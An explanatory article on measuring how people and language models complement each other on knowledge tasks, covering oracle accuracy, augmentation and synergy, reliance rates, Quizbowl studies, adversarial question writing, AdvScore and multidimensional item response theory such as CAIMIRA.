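# Human-AI complementarity in knowledge tasks: measuring what people and language models each contribute

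## What it means for people and models to complement each other

Human-AI complementarity means that people and AI systems succeed on different questions, so some combination of the two could beat either alone. In knowledge tasks, people answer questions, search for information or write, and the AI system is usually a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To find out whether a pairing is worthwhile, an evaluator needs to score the person alone and the model alone (the solo baselines), then the two together, all on the same questions.

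Most published scores measure the model alone. They come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The tester gives the model each question in full and often accepts only a single letter in reply. Someone using a chatbot may instead type only part of the question, leave out the answer options, ask a follow-up, or doubt the model's answer.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared how accurately models answer questions alone with how accurately people answer them using those models. Online workers answered 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b (both are models from 2024, far behind those of late 2026). When the models answered alone in free text, GPT-4o scored an average of 25 percentage points higher than Llama. When people used the models, the difference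 shrank to 9 points for those who used the chatbot from the start and 5 points for those who first tried the question themselves.

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that contests of solo AI against solo humans steer developers towards replacing people. They want evaluators across the field to measure instead how much more a person can achieve with the system than without it. The claim about steering is hard to test, but the case for measuring pairs doesn't depend on it. They also give a narrower reason, taken from Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), that a more accurate model can be a worse partner if people find it harder to predict when it will fail. Kulveit and colleagues mostly accept the objection that testing with people is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark. They would keep solo tests for basic screening, use simulated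 users for quick iteration, and save real participants for systems close to deployment.

### The four cells

Give a person and a model the same 100 questions, separately, and each question lands in one of four cells. Suppose the counts come out like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 50 | 10 |
| **Person wrong** | 20 | 20 |

The person scores 60 and the model scores 70. (The numbers are imaginary, though not far from the 41%, 28%, 9% and 22% for both, model only, person only and neither that Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found with online workers and GPT-5-mini.)

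The two cells that matter for complementarity are those where one partner is right and the other is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the share of questions that people get right and the model gets wrong the *opportunity*, here 10%. They call the share that the model gets right and people get wrong the *risk*, here 20%. These names make sense for someone who already has the model's answers and is deciding whether to replace some of them with people's. A replacement in the first cell corrects an error, while one in the second introduces an error. The name "risk" can be confusing at first because, from the person's side, that cell is where the model could help.

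The *oracle accuracy* is the score of a hypothetical chooser who picks a correct answer whenever either partner gave one. It is the highest score the pair could reach by choosing between their answers. In the example it is 50 + 20 + 10 = 80.

The oracle beats the model by the questions that only the person got right, which is the opportunity (80 − 70 = 10). It beats the person by the questions that only the model got right, which is the risk (80 − 60 = 20). The better partner's score is closer to the oracle's, so the largest possible gain over that partner is the smaller of opportunity and risk, which here is 10 points. If either cell is empty, one partner got right every question that the other did, and choosing between their answers can't improve on that partner.

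The two solo scores don't determine this gain. With the person at 60 and the model at 70, it can be anything from 0 to 30 points. If the person is right only where the model is also right, the opportunity and the gain are both zero. If they never fail on the same question, both are right on 30, only the model on 40, and only the person on 30, so the oracle scores 100, which is 30 points above the model alone.

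Shi and colleagues measure this overlap as excess joint error. If the two partners' mistakes were unrelated, a person who fails 40% of the time and a model that fails 30% of the time would both fail on 12% of questions (0.4 × 0.3). In the example they both fail on 20%, an excess of 8 points. The opportunity is also 8 points smaller, at 10% instead of the 18% (0.6 × 0.3) expected if errors were unrelated.

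*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces the differences between human and model errors to two sources. The first is information. A radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical history, while a model that is given only the scan can do neither. The second is capability, meaning that two partners with identical information process it differently. A model can detect very small variations across large amounts of data, and people can draw on a lifetime of learning how the physical and social world works.

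Some of the outcomes in such a table are luck. On questions with four options, someone guessing at random would correctly answer seven or eight of the 30 questions the model missed, and all of those would count as opportunity. "The person" is also often several people, and the cells depend on whether the evaluator uses their individual answers or their majority vote. Xu and colleagues' workers scored 43.5% individually and 49.9% by majority vote.

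### Augmentation and synergy

So far the person and the model have answered separately. Now suppose the person sees the model's answers and makes the final decision. Assume the pair still answers correctly the 50 questions both had right and still misses the 20 neither had right. Of the 10 questions only the person had right, the person keeps the correct answer on 4. Of the 20 only the model had right, the person adopts the model's answer on 14. The team scores 50 + 4 + 14 = 68.

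In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish two ways to judge how well a person works with a model. *Augmentation* means that the person with the model does better than the person alone. Here the pair scored 68 and the person alone scored 60, a gain of 8 points. *Synergy* means that the pair does better than the better of the two working alone. The model alone scored 70, so the pair fell 2 points short of synergy's baseline.

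The synergy was minus 2 because the person corrected 4 of the model's errors but introduced 6 new ones, relative to the model's score of 70. If the pair had kept 7 of the person's 10 correct answers, with everything else the same, the score would have been 71 and the synergy plus 1.

Real experiments produce both signs. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one design that other researchers ran on several tasks, with workers from the same pool and an AI of the same accuracy, 73%. On spotting fake hotel reviews the people alone managed 55% and the pair 69%, which is 14 points of augmentation and a synergy of minus 4. On classifying birds the people alone managed 81% and the pair 90%, a synergy of plus 9. (Across the 106 experiments in their review, which appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, the average was augmentation without synergy.)

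The right comparison depends on the available alternatives. If law, ethics or safety requires a human decision, the model cannot answer alone, so augmentation is the natural measure. When either the person or the model could do the job alone, a pair with negative synergy is a worse choice than its better member, at least on accuracy.

A team that discusses a question can also reach a correct answer that neither partner gave alone. The oracle can't, because it only chooses between their two finished answers. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and a model that reports no cancer. The radiologist looks at the region of the scan that led to the model's verdict and concludes that there is a benign growth, which neither had proposed. But discussion can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In Hemmer and colleagues' worked example of 25 questions,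 the team solves 3 that both partners had failed alone and loses 2 that the model alone would have got right, so discussion produces a net gain of 1.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The team that scored 68 fell 12 short of the oracle. On 6 of the 10 questions that only the person had right, the person showed *over-reliance* by giving up a correct answer for a wrong one from the model. On 6 of the 20 that only the model had right, the person showed *under-reliance* by keeping a wrong answer, or finding none, even though the model offered the right one.

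Six lapses each, then. The rates are another matter, because they depend on what one divides by:

| Lapses as a share of | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the lapse was possible | 6 of 10 = 60% | 6 of 20 = 30% |
| Questions the person first had right (left) or wrong (right) | 6 of 60 = 10% | 6 of 40 = 15% |
| All questions | 6 of 100 = 6% | 6 of 100 = 6% |

This person appears far too trusting in the first row, slightly too stubborn in the second, and balanced between the two faults in the third, so a rate means very little without its denominator.

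The first row is arguably the best measure of judgement, because it leaves out the questions on which there was nothing to judge. It also corresponds to two ratios that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023; *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. Relative AI reliance is the share of the person's wrong answers that they correct when the model offers the right one (14 of 20, or 70%). Relative self-reliance is the share of the person's right answers that they keep when the model offers a wrong one (4 of 10, or 40%). Both ratios measure successes, so each equals 100% minus the corresponding lapse rate in the first row.

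*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used Schemmer's approach and ten used an older convention, which considers only the advice and the final answer. Under the older convention, any wrong final answer after wrong advice counts as over-reliance, even if the person didn't have the right answer to begin with. For the same team, this would include the 20 questions neither partner could answer correctly, so over-reliance would be 26 of the model's 30 errors, or 87%. Under-reliance would be 6 of the 70 questions the model got right, or about 9%.

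The older convention does have one practical advantage, which is that people don't have to give a first answer. Schemmer's ratios require one, and asking for it may change how people behave. Chang and colleagues worried about this, so they ran their study both with and without a first attempt.

The person needs some way to tell which of the model's answers to doubt, and the usual guide is the model's stated confidence. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated model reports 80% confidence on each of 50 answers, about 40 of them will be right. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a model that reported 70% confidence on all 100 questions above would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the person find its 30 mistakes.

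### Quizbowl

Several studies that measure people and models on the same questions use Quizbowl, a team trivia game with two kinds of question. The rules below are from the tournaments that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran for *AI, Take the Wheel*, with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents that used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A *tossup* is a question for one player at a time. A moderator reads out a series of clues that starts hard and gets easier. Any player on either team can interrupt by buzzing, but must then answer at once, without conferring. A correct answer earns 10 points. A wrong answer shuts the whole team out of the question, and costs 5 points if the buzz came before the end. Waiting makes the answer easier but gives the other team time to buzz first, so good players need to judge how likely they are to be right as well as know the answer. Researchers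 can use the timing of the buzz to see how many clues the player needed.

The team that wins the tossup gets a *bonus*, a set of three questions on a common theme, worth 10 points each, which the team discusses before answering. In Gor and colleagues' version, each team has up to three people and two AI teammates. The people first agree on an answer by themselves. They then see both AI teammates' guesses, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and settle on a final answer, which is the only one that counts towards the score.

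Because the first answer is recorded, each bonus question can be placed in its cell of the table. The results also illustrate the problem with denominators. Gor and colleagues report over-reliance in 1.7% of the 666 cases in which people were right at first. In most of those cases, at least one AI teammate agreed with them, so they had little temptation to switch. In the 62 cases where neither agreed, the rate was 12.9%.

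## Choosing questions that leave room for both

The choice of questions limits how much a person and a model can gain by working together. A person can correct a model only where the model is wrong, so the possible gain from corrections can't be larger than the model's error rate or the person's own score. Evaluators call the space that errors leave for improvement *headroom*.

Xu and colleagues found that SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, left people almost no room to improve on the model. GPT-5-mini answered all but three of the 180 test questions correctly (98.3%), so even choosing perfectly between its answers and a person's would have gained only 1.7 points. They therefore dropped the set from their tests of routing, which uses rules to pick the person's or the model's answer for each question. They added FACTS Search, whose questions require looking things up. On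 that set, the model scored 86.7% and people scored 69.4% by majority vote.

Very hard questions also leave little room. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the same model scored 19.3% and people scored 12.5%. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either had it would gain at most 12.5 points over the model, and less in practice because the model and people get some of the same questions right. By comparison, two partners who each score 50% could gain up to 50 points.

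### Screening the candidates

Shi and colleagues were studying how people oversee AI, so they required each task to resemble real oversight work, such as auditing a model or monitoring it. Someone with another purpose would put their own kind of task there. The rest of their list carries over to almost any study:

- The reference answers are at least 90% accurate and come from experts or a curated answer key.
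- A screening model scores below 70% on a trial sample (they used 100 to 200 randomly chosen questions).
- The task reflects something people use AI for now or soon will.
- The terms of use permit the study and, where possible, let others have the questions.
- The person, the model and the answer key can each supply an answer in the same form.

The 90% rule is fairly loose. In Shi and colleagues' final suite, people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of questions. If one reference answer in ten were wrong, a good part of these could be mislabelled questions that the model answered correctly while people made the same mistake as the answer key. The 70% line is also approximate, since a model whose true rate is 70% will usually score between about 61% and 79% on a sample of 100. It also applies only to the model, although a nearly perfect person would leave just as little room for the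 pair to improve. Xu and colleagues wanted both partners below about 85% on their deception-detection questions.

Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty candidate benchmarks and kept eight. They most often rejected a benchmark because a model had already nearly solved it. Their screening model scored 95.8% at detecting backdoors in APPS code and 96% on School of Reward Hacks. Scores on OS-Harm, converted to a yes-or-no task, ranged from 82% to 98%. They rejected other candidates because a language model graded the answers and nobody had checked its grades against people's, or because they could not obtain the benchmark.

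They also withdrew two sets after admitting them. One was unrealistic and slow for people to answer, and the other overlapped with a set they already had. They disclosed both withdrawals because a team that can quietly drop sets late in a study can also drop those with inconvenient results.

Even a good question set can acquire a flaw when it is prepared for a study. In Xu and colleagues' copy of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correct answer was always Option 1. They doubt this made much difference, but shuffling the options would have removed the uncertainty.

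### One clue at a time

An ordinary question yields only a right or wrong answer. On a Quizbowl tossup, the timing of the buzz can also separate two players who both answer correctly.

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 243 such questions, with 1,236 sentences of clues. Every sentence points to the one correct answer, so each can also serve as a question by itself. Each clue gives the evaluator another chance to catch a player who is confident in a wrong answer. One question begins with an artist who cloned "a certain feature" using a relative's genetic material, and ends by asking for a Dutch painter's portraits of himself with a bandaged ear. GPT-4o buzzed early with "Rodin statues", while the human team waited and correctly said Van Gogh's self-portraits. GPT-4o might not have made this mistake if it had heard the whole question before answering.

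The two ways to collect people's answers to questions like these both have drawbacks. Sung and colleagues first asked fifteen players to guess after every clue. This gave a complete record, but the task was tedious, and one player called it "remarkably hard". The researchers then switched to live matches, which are quick and fun but record only the moment when a team buzzes.

Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, used assumptions to fill in answers that players hadn't given. They took questions and player records from Protobowl, an online Quizbowl platform, and turned each question into several items, with the first clue alone, then the first two together, and so on, making 3,042 items in all. They counted a player who was right after the third clue as also right after the fourth and fifth, and one who was wrong after the third as also wrong after the first and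 second. This is reasonable if every clue makes the question easier for everyone, but not if a later clue is misleading. Items made from the same question also share an answer, so the 3,042 items carry much less information than 3,042 separate questions would.

### Writing questions against a model

When existing question sets have too little headroom, an evaluator can use human-in-the-loop adversarial writing, in which people write new questions to defeat a model and see its answers as they write. For *GRACE*, Sung and colleagues hired six experienced trivia writers and ten editors. As a writer typed, the interface showed GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence, and the point at which it would have buzzed. The writers were told to keep the model wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence while making sure that most people could answer by the end.

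One question had the answer "three". Its second sentence originally said that this number of characters appears in the name of a Chinese classic, and GPT-3.5 answered correctly. The editor reworded the opening until the model failed but people could still work out the answer.

A bad question will fool a model too. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi, and might have the same success rate as "Who founded Tbilisi?", which is hard but fair. To tell such questions apart, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore. It rests on item response theory, which estimates test-takers' skills and questions' difficulties together from right and wrong answers. For each question,

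AdvScore = margin ÷ (1 + disagreement) × (1 + discriminability)

The margin is a skilled person's estimated chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's, where "skilled" means above the average of one's own group. Disagreement is how much the estimated chance of answering correctly varies among the most skilled people. Discriminability runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for questions that separate strong answerers sharply from weak ones. A set's score is the average over its questions.

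They applied it to four datasets, using ten models released up to 2024. TrickMe is a 2019 collection of adversarial Quizbowl questions, FM2 is a 2021 fact-checking set, Bamboogle is a 2022 set of two-step general-knowledge questions, and AdvQA is their own dataset.

| Question set | Margin | Disagreement | Discriminability | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
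| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

A negative score means that the questions were easier for the models than for people. The discount for disagreement is small, lowering AdvQA's score by about 7%. An ambiguous question scores low mostly because its margin is small, since skilled people and skilled models have about the same chance of answering correctly when skill doesn't help.

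Sung and colleagues did much of their quality control before any scoring. Crowdworkers had written too many ambiguous questions in early trials, so the team turned to trivia experts, who wrote 399. An editor cut some of these, and others were dropped after complaints from players who tried to answer them, leaving 182.

A question set for testing human-AI pairs needs some questions that favour people and some that favour the model. AdvScore doesn't measure this complementarity. Its margin would be largest if people got every question right and the model got every one wrong, but the pair could then gain nothing over the people alone.

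Gor and colleagues tried to write such a set for their tournaments with AI teammates. Their writers aimed for questions that required precise recall and links between distant fields, which are hard for people, and questions that used cultural references and indirect hints, which are hard for models. AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 beat teams of experienced players by more than 20 percentage points on 45% of the bonus questions. The human teams won by that much on only 11%, even though the writers knew the models' weak spots. Another 18% were hard for both, and the rest were balanced.

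### Leaked questions and mismarked answers

Because the Protobowl questions have been public since 2011, Gor and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether near-perfect scores from models such as GPT-4 Turbo come from reasoning or from questions that appeared in their training data. Xu and colleagues raise the same concern about GPT-5-mini, since they took most of their questions from public sets, but neither team tested whether the training data included the questions.

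Memorised answers would make the model look stronger and shrink the opportunity, so an old set would understate what people could add on new questions. The natural check is to write fresh questions of the same kind and see whether the model's score drops. *GRACE* can't serve as that check, because its questions are both new and deliberately hard for models, and either could lower the score. (Keen players may have practised on the old questions too.)

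Marking can also distort the comparison. A program that requires an exact match will reject "JFK" if the answer key has "John F. Kennedy". To avoid this, Gor and colleagues compared each answer with a list of aliases and accepted it if enough of the characters matched. They tuned the threshold against human judgements on a small sample. For *GRACE*, Sung and colleagues used an automatic matcher and had editors verify the results.

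It matters whether people's and AI agents' answers are graded in the same way. In the AI-teammate tournaments, human judges checked answers and settled disputed cases, but an automatic matcher determined whether the AI agents' own answers were correct. If the matcher is stricter than the judges, it marks some of the agents' correct answers as wrong. Each of those that the people also got right is then counted as an opportunity for complementarity when both were correct.

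Shi and colleagues found a serious marking error in their own data. Each question from CulturalBench, a set about cultural knowledge, asks for four true-or-false judgements, and their marking program accepted only one format. It silently discarded 25.8% of the answers from people working alone, who had typed answers such as "1. TRUE", but only 0.08% from people using one of the AI-assisted interfaces, which restricted what they could type. That difference accounted for most of the apparent advantage of AI assistance on this set. A program that accepted more formats recovered 1,376 of the 11,043 ratings. Counting the answers discarded in each condition would reveal this kind of error early.

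### Questions chosen because the model fails

Adversarial writing is inherently circular. Suppose a person and a model each get 70% of a large pool of questions right and their errors are unrelated. If we keep only the questions the model missed, the person still scores 70% while the model scores zero. The two are equally able, so the whole gap comes from the selection. Real sets are less extreme because the model in the writing interface is usually older than the models tested later. But Gor and colleagues acknowledge that their questions deliberately exploit known AI weaknesses, and that a model's failures in ordinary work may be harder to predict.

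Screening causes a milder version of the same problem. Xu and colleagues looked for sets on which AI substantially outperforms laypeople, and found the model 19 points ahead. Shi and colleagues required that a screening model score poorly, and found people and the model within 3 points of each other. The studies used different models and tasks, so selection may not explain all of the difference, but neither gap estimates how people and models compare in general.

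To get a fair sample, the evaluator would draw at random from the questions the pair will actually face, before seeing how either partner does, and decide in advance which tools each may use. (Xu and colleagues let participants search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively, so people working "alone" could still get help from AI.) The easy questions have to stay in the count. If a fifth of the work resembles Shi and colleagues' suite, with its 12.7% opportunity, and the model gets 98% of the rest right, the opportunity over all the work is at most about 4%.

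When the useful cases are that rare, people spend most of their time on questions where they can't help. Using effect sizes from an earlier study, Xu and colleagues calculated that 250 questions would be enough to detect the difference between people and AI, but that detecting the smaller advantage of a combination over AI alone would take 1,500. With a screened or adversarial set, evaluators can find useful cases in less time and see where people add something. To say how often people do, evaluators also need to know what share of ordinary questions the set represents.

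Every question set loses its headroom as models improve. TrickMe had the highest AdvScore of the four sets against the models of 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years, and GPT-4 could answer 80% of its questions given only 60% of the clues. FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores from 2022 onwards, within about a year of publication. AdvQA declined least, but its score of 0.31 was measured against models at least two years older than the best of late 2026. SimpleQA Verified had almost no headroom left against GPT-5-mini in 2025, the year both came out. A screening result therefore applies only to the model that produced it, and an evaluator should repeat the screening with the model that will be in the pair, shortly before paying people to answer.

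## Estimating skills from right and wrong answers

Suppose a test is half literature and half history. A person gets 80% of the literature questions and 50% of the history questions right, and a model does the reverse. Both score 65%, so they look interchangeable if we compare only overall accuracy. Splitting the scores by subject shows the difference, but only in terms of the categories used to label the questions. The person might instead be better at questions that describe the answer indirectly, which happen to be more common in literature.

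Item response theory (IRT), which AdvScore is based on, estimates skills from the answers themselves. It also helps compare test-takers who answered different questions, since someone who got 60% on a hard set may be more skilled than someone who got 80% on an easy one.

### One scale

The simplest version gives every test-taker one number for skill, *s*, and every question one number for difficulty, *d*. The chance of a correct answer is

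P = σ(s − d), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose skill equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. That chance is 73% if their skill is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

These skills are *latent*, meaning nobody observes them directly. A program starts with arbitrary values for every skill and difficulty, calculates how probable the recorded answers would be under those values, and adjusts the values until that probability stops increasing. A question that strong test-takers miss gets a high difficulty, and a test-taker who answers such questions correctly gets a high skill.

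Exam boards often use a longer formula, which Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, apply to language models:

P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(s − d))

Here *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, and *a* (discrimination) is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

Neither formula can represent the person and the model in the example, because the person does better on literature and the model does better on history. The person's *s* would have to be higher than the model's to fit the literature results and lower to fit the history results. The best compromise gives both the same skill and predicts 65% accuracy for each in both subjects. An evaluator who believed this would see no reason to give the literature questions to the person and the history questions to the model, although doing so would raise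 the score to 80%.

### Several scales

Multidimensional IRT gives each test-taker a separate number for each skill, and each question a set of weights, α, for how much each skill matters to it. With two skills,

P = σ(s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ − d)

Taschetto and Fileto used a version with four skills, one for each subject area of the ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam. They estimated the question parameters from human candidates' answers and then placed ten models from 2024 and 2025 on the same scales. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 had almost the same overall accuracy (74.9% and 75.4%), but their estimated maths skills were −0.42 and 1.69, a gap of about two standard deviations of the candidates' skills. In this case, accuracy by subject would also have shown the difference, since GPT-4o got 30% of the maths questions right and DeepSeek R1 got 68%.

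Some of the other estimates are harder to accept. Llama 4 Scout answered fewer maths questions correctly than Llama 4 Maverick (27% against 32%), yet its estimated maths skill was higher (0.80 against −0.62). IRT can reverse an order because its estimates depend on which questions a test-taker gets right, but a reversal this large on 45 questions a year is a reason to check how well the IRT model fits the data before relying on the profile.

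Adding skills also worsens the problem of *identifiability*, which is that different sets of numbers can fit the answers equally well. The one-scale formula already has a mild form of this problem. Adding 1 to every skill and every difficulty leaves each s − d unchanged, so the evaluator has to fix the zero point. With several skills, we can also double everyone's literature skill and halve every question's literature weight without changing any prediction. We can even redefine the skills. "Literature" and "history" could become "trivia in general" and "literature rather than history", and with suitable weights every prediction would stay the same.

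A common precaution is to allow only positive weights. This excludes some of the alternatives (a history question would need a negative weight on "literature rather than history"), but not all of them, as Gor and colleagues point out. The usual next step is to add assumptions about how the parameters are distributed, but they note that this makes the fitting unstable when there are many skills. Standard multidimensional IRT also treats questions as unrelated ID numbers, so it can't predict performance on a question that nobody has answered yet.

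### CAIMIRA

Gor and colleagues designed CAIMIRA (Content-aware, Identifiable, and Multidimensional Item Response Analysis) to deal with both problems. They introduced it in *Do great minds think alike?*, the study of Protobowl players and AI systems. Its formula is

P = σ((s − d)ᵀr)

Each letter now stands for a list with one entry per skill. The test-taker has skills *s*, and the question has difficulties *d* and relevances *r*. The ᵀ means we multiply matching entries and add the results. The relevances are positive and sum to 1, so each is the share of the question that its skill accounts for.

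In an example with two skills, literature and history, a question has difficulty (0.5, 0), the person's skills are (1.5, 0.5), and the model's are (0.5, 2.0). Subtracting the difficulty leaves (1.0, 0.5) for the person and (0, 2.0) for the model.

| Relevance of (literature, history) | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so P = 0.71 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4, so P = 0.60 |
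| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so P = 0.65 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6, so P = 0.83 |

The person is the better choice for questions mostly about literature and the model for questions mostly about history, a pattern that a single scale could not represent.

In CAIMIRA, strength in one skill always makes up for weakness in another. In the first row, the model's literature skill only matches the literature difficulty, which by itself would give 0.50, and its history skill raises this to 0.60. This assumption seems reasonable for a question with two routes to the answer, such as one about a novel that could be recognised from its plot or from the war it describes, but wrong for a question that requires both skills.

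CAIMIRA computes relevance and difficulty from text. A small language model called SBERT first turns the text into an *embedding*, **e**, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Training then finds two tables of weights, W_R and W_D, and a list of constants, b_R, which convert the embedding into raw values:

r′ = W_R **e** + b_R and d′ = W_D **e**

The *softmax* function converts the raw relevances into shares by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their total. For example, raw values of 1.39 and 0 have exponentials of 4 and 1, which give shares of 0.8 and 0.2. CAIMIRA fixes the zero point for each skill by subtracting the skill's average difficulty over all the questions, so that the average becomes zero. Because the relevances must sum to 1, doubling a skill can no longer be offset by halving its weight on every question.

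Only the weighted total of a question's difficulties affects the prediction. With relevance (0.8, 0.2), difficulties of (0.5, 0) and (0, 2) both give a total of 0.4, so no number of answers to that one question could tell them apart. How the system divides the total among skills depends on the assumption that difficulty follows from the embedding by a fixed set of weights, and on the penalties used in training. An evaluator should therefore trust the total more than the split. Training the system several times from different starting values would show whether it finds the same skills each time.

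The quantity that training minimises, the *loss*, has two parts:

Loss = average of −log(probability given to what happened) + λ_d × Σ|d| + λ_s × Σ|s|

If CAIMIRA gives the person a 71% chance and the person is right, that answer adds 0.34 to the sum that is averaged. If the person is wrong, it adds 1.24, so confident wrong predictions add the most. The second part adds up the sizes of all the difficulties and skills, which discourages extreme values that the answers don't support. Gor and colleagues made this penalty very light (both λs are 0.00001). The system has only about 25,000 adjustable numbers, and they trained it in 20 minutes on one graphics card.

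CAIMIRA takes questions as text, so it can estimate the relevance and difficulty of new ones. But the text that Gor and colleagues fed to SBERT included the correct answer and a summary of the answer's Wikipedia page. That works for analysing a test with an answer key, whereas someone deciding whether a person or a model should take an incoming question wouldn't have the answer and would need to train a version without either. CAIMIRA also has to be retrained to cover new test-takers, such as a newly released model.

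### How 155 players became 20 test-takers

About 70 AI systems and 155 human players gave more than 300,000 responses to the study's 3,042 clue-by-clue items. The systems ranged from small language models to GPT-4o, and included search programs that look up Wikipedia pages. Some of these programs got credit if the answer appeared anywhere in the passages they returned (up to ten documents), which is much easier than giving the answer.

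Most players had attempted only a few dozen questions, and just five had answered more than 1,500. Gor and colleagues therefore combined players of similar skill into artificial test-takers. They made five groups of 5 players, five of 10 and five of 15, chosen to cover as many questions as possible, and added five single players, for a total of 20 test-takers. When several members of a group had answered the same question, the majority answer counted as the group's. If there was no majority, the program drew an answer at random in proportion to the votes.

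A group of this kind doesn't perform much like one person. The groups of 15 got 90.6% of the items right, against 84.2% for the single players. Part of the gain presumably comes from voting, which also raised the scores of Xu and colleagues' workers. Another part could come from specialisation. If the science enthusiasts in a group attempt the science questions and the readers attempt the literature questions, the group will look strong at both even if no member is. Its skill profile would then be flatter than any real partner's, which would hide the unevenness that complementarity depends on. The five single players avoid this problem, but people who answer 1,500 trivia questions for fun are not typical of people in general.

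The other weak point is backfilling, the rule that fills in a player's missing answers on the assumption that extra clues never hurt. The AI systems answered every item separately, so they could give the right answer after two clues and a wrong one after three. A player's backfilled record can't include such a lapse. Researchers could check the assumption using the trial for *GRACE* in which players guessed after every clue, by counting how often players gave up a correct answer after seeing more clues.

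Players also chose when to answer, and backfilling only partly corrects for this. In a hypothetical group of 100 players hearing the same question, 20 buzz after the first clue, and 16 of them are right. The other 80 wait until the end, when 60 are right and 20 are wrong. Backfilling marks those last 20 as wrong on the first clue too. It leaves out the 60, because players who are right at the end may or may not have known the answer after the first clue. The first clue is therefore recorded as 16 right out of 40, or 40%, although perhaps only 16 of the 100 players knew the answer at that point.

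This would overstate people's skill most on items with a single clue. Gor and colleagues grouped their items by type of difficulty, and the hardest group, which consisted mostly of single-clue items, was the only one in which individual players beat GPT-4 Turbo, by 76% to 50%. The players may well have been better at such questions, but some of their lead could come from being able to wait.

### Naming the skills

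Gor and colleagues chose the number of skills by training versions of CAIMIRA with different numbers and comparing their loss on validation data. The loss stopped improving noticeably after five skills. This result is specific to these questions and test-takers, since a question set without science questions could hardly produce a science skill.

The five skills are only columns of numbers at this stage, so Gor and colleagues interpreted them using logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a list of features. For each skill, the outcome was whether a question's relevance to it exceeded 0.6. The features included the topic, the number of clues, references to time, measures of grammar and vocabulary, and how closely the question matched the answer's Wikipedia page. They then named each skill after the features that best predicted it, drawing on a standard classification of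 educational goals. For example, they called the first skill "abductive recall" because it tends to be relevant to questions that avoid names and have little in common with the answer's Wikipedia page.

The regression supports a description of the questions, but the name "abductive recall" also describes how the test-taker answers them, by forming a hypothesis from vague hints and then retrieving a fact that fits. Right and wrong answers can't show that anyone did this, since a player might have memorised the same obscure clue from an old tournament. A better test of the name would be to have writers produce new questions from the description alone and see whether the test-takers CAIMIRA predicts will do best on them actually do.

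The skills that such methods find also depend on who takes the test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues identified three separate abilities in an early collection of language models, while Ilić and Gignac identified a general factor, which they called "artificial general ability", in a much larger collection. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) supports a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

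This doesn't contradict CAIMIRA, because a benchmark score averages over many questions and can hide differences between them, and models that range from weak to strong will differ mainly in overall strength. But it does suggest that evaluators should check whether a multidimensional profile predicts held-out answers better than a single scale. If one scale does almost as well as five, there is little evidence for separate skills. Comparing people with models seems more likely to require separate skills than comparing models with each other.

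### Does a skill mean the same thing for both?

CAIMIRA's formula has no term for whether the test-taker is a person or a model, so it assumes that a person and a model with equal levels of all five skills have the same chance of answering any given question correctly. Psychometricians call this *measurement invariance*. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparisons between people and language models are not valid without it, using a personality test as the example. A question violates measurement invariance when equally able members of two groups have different chances of answering it correctly, which is called *differential item functioning* (DIF).

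*Psychometric Alignment* (2024) describes a rough check that estimates each question's difficulty separately from people's answers and from models' answers. If the two sets of difficulties largely agree, people and models can share a scale.

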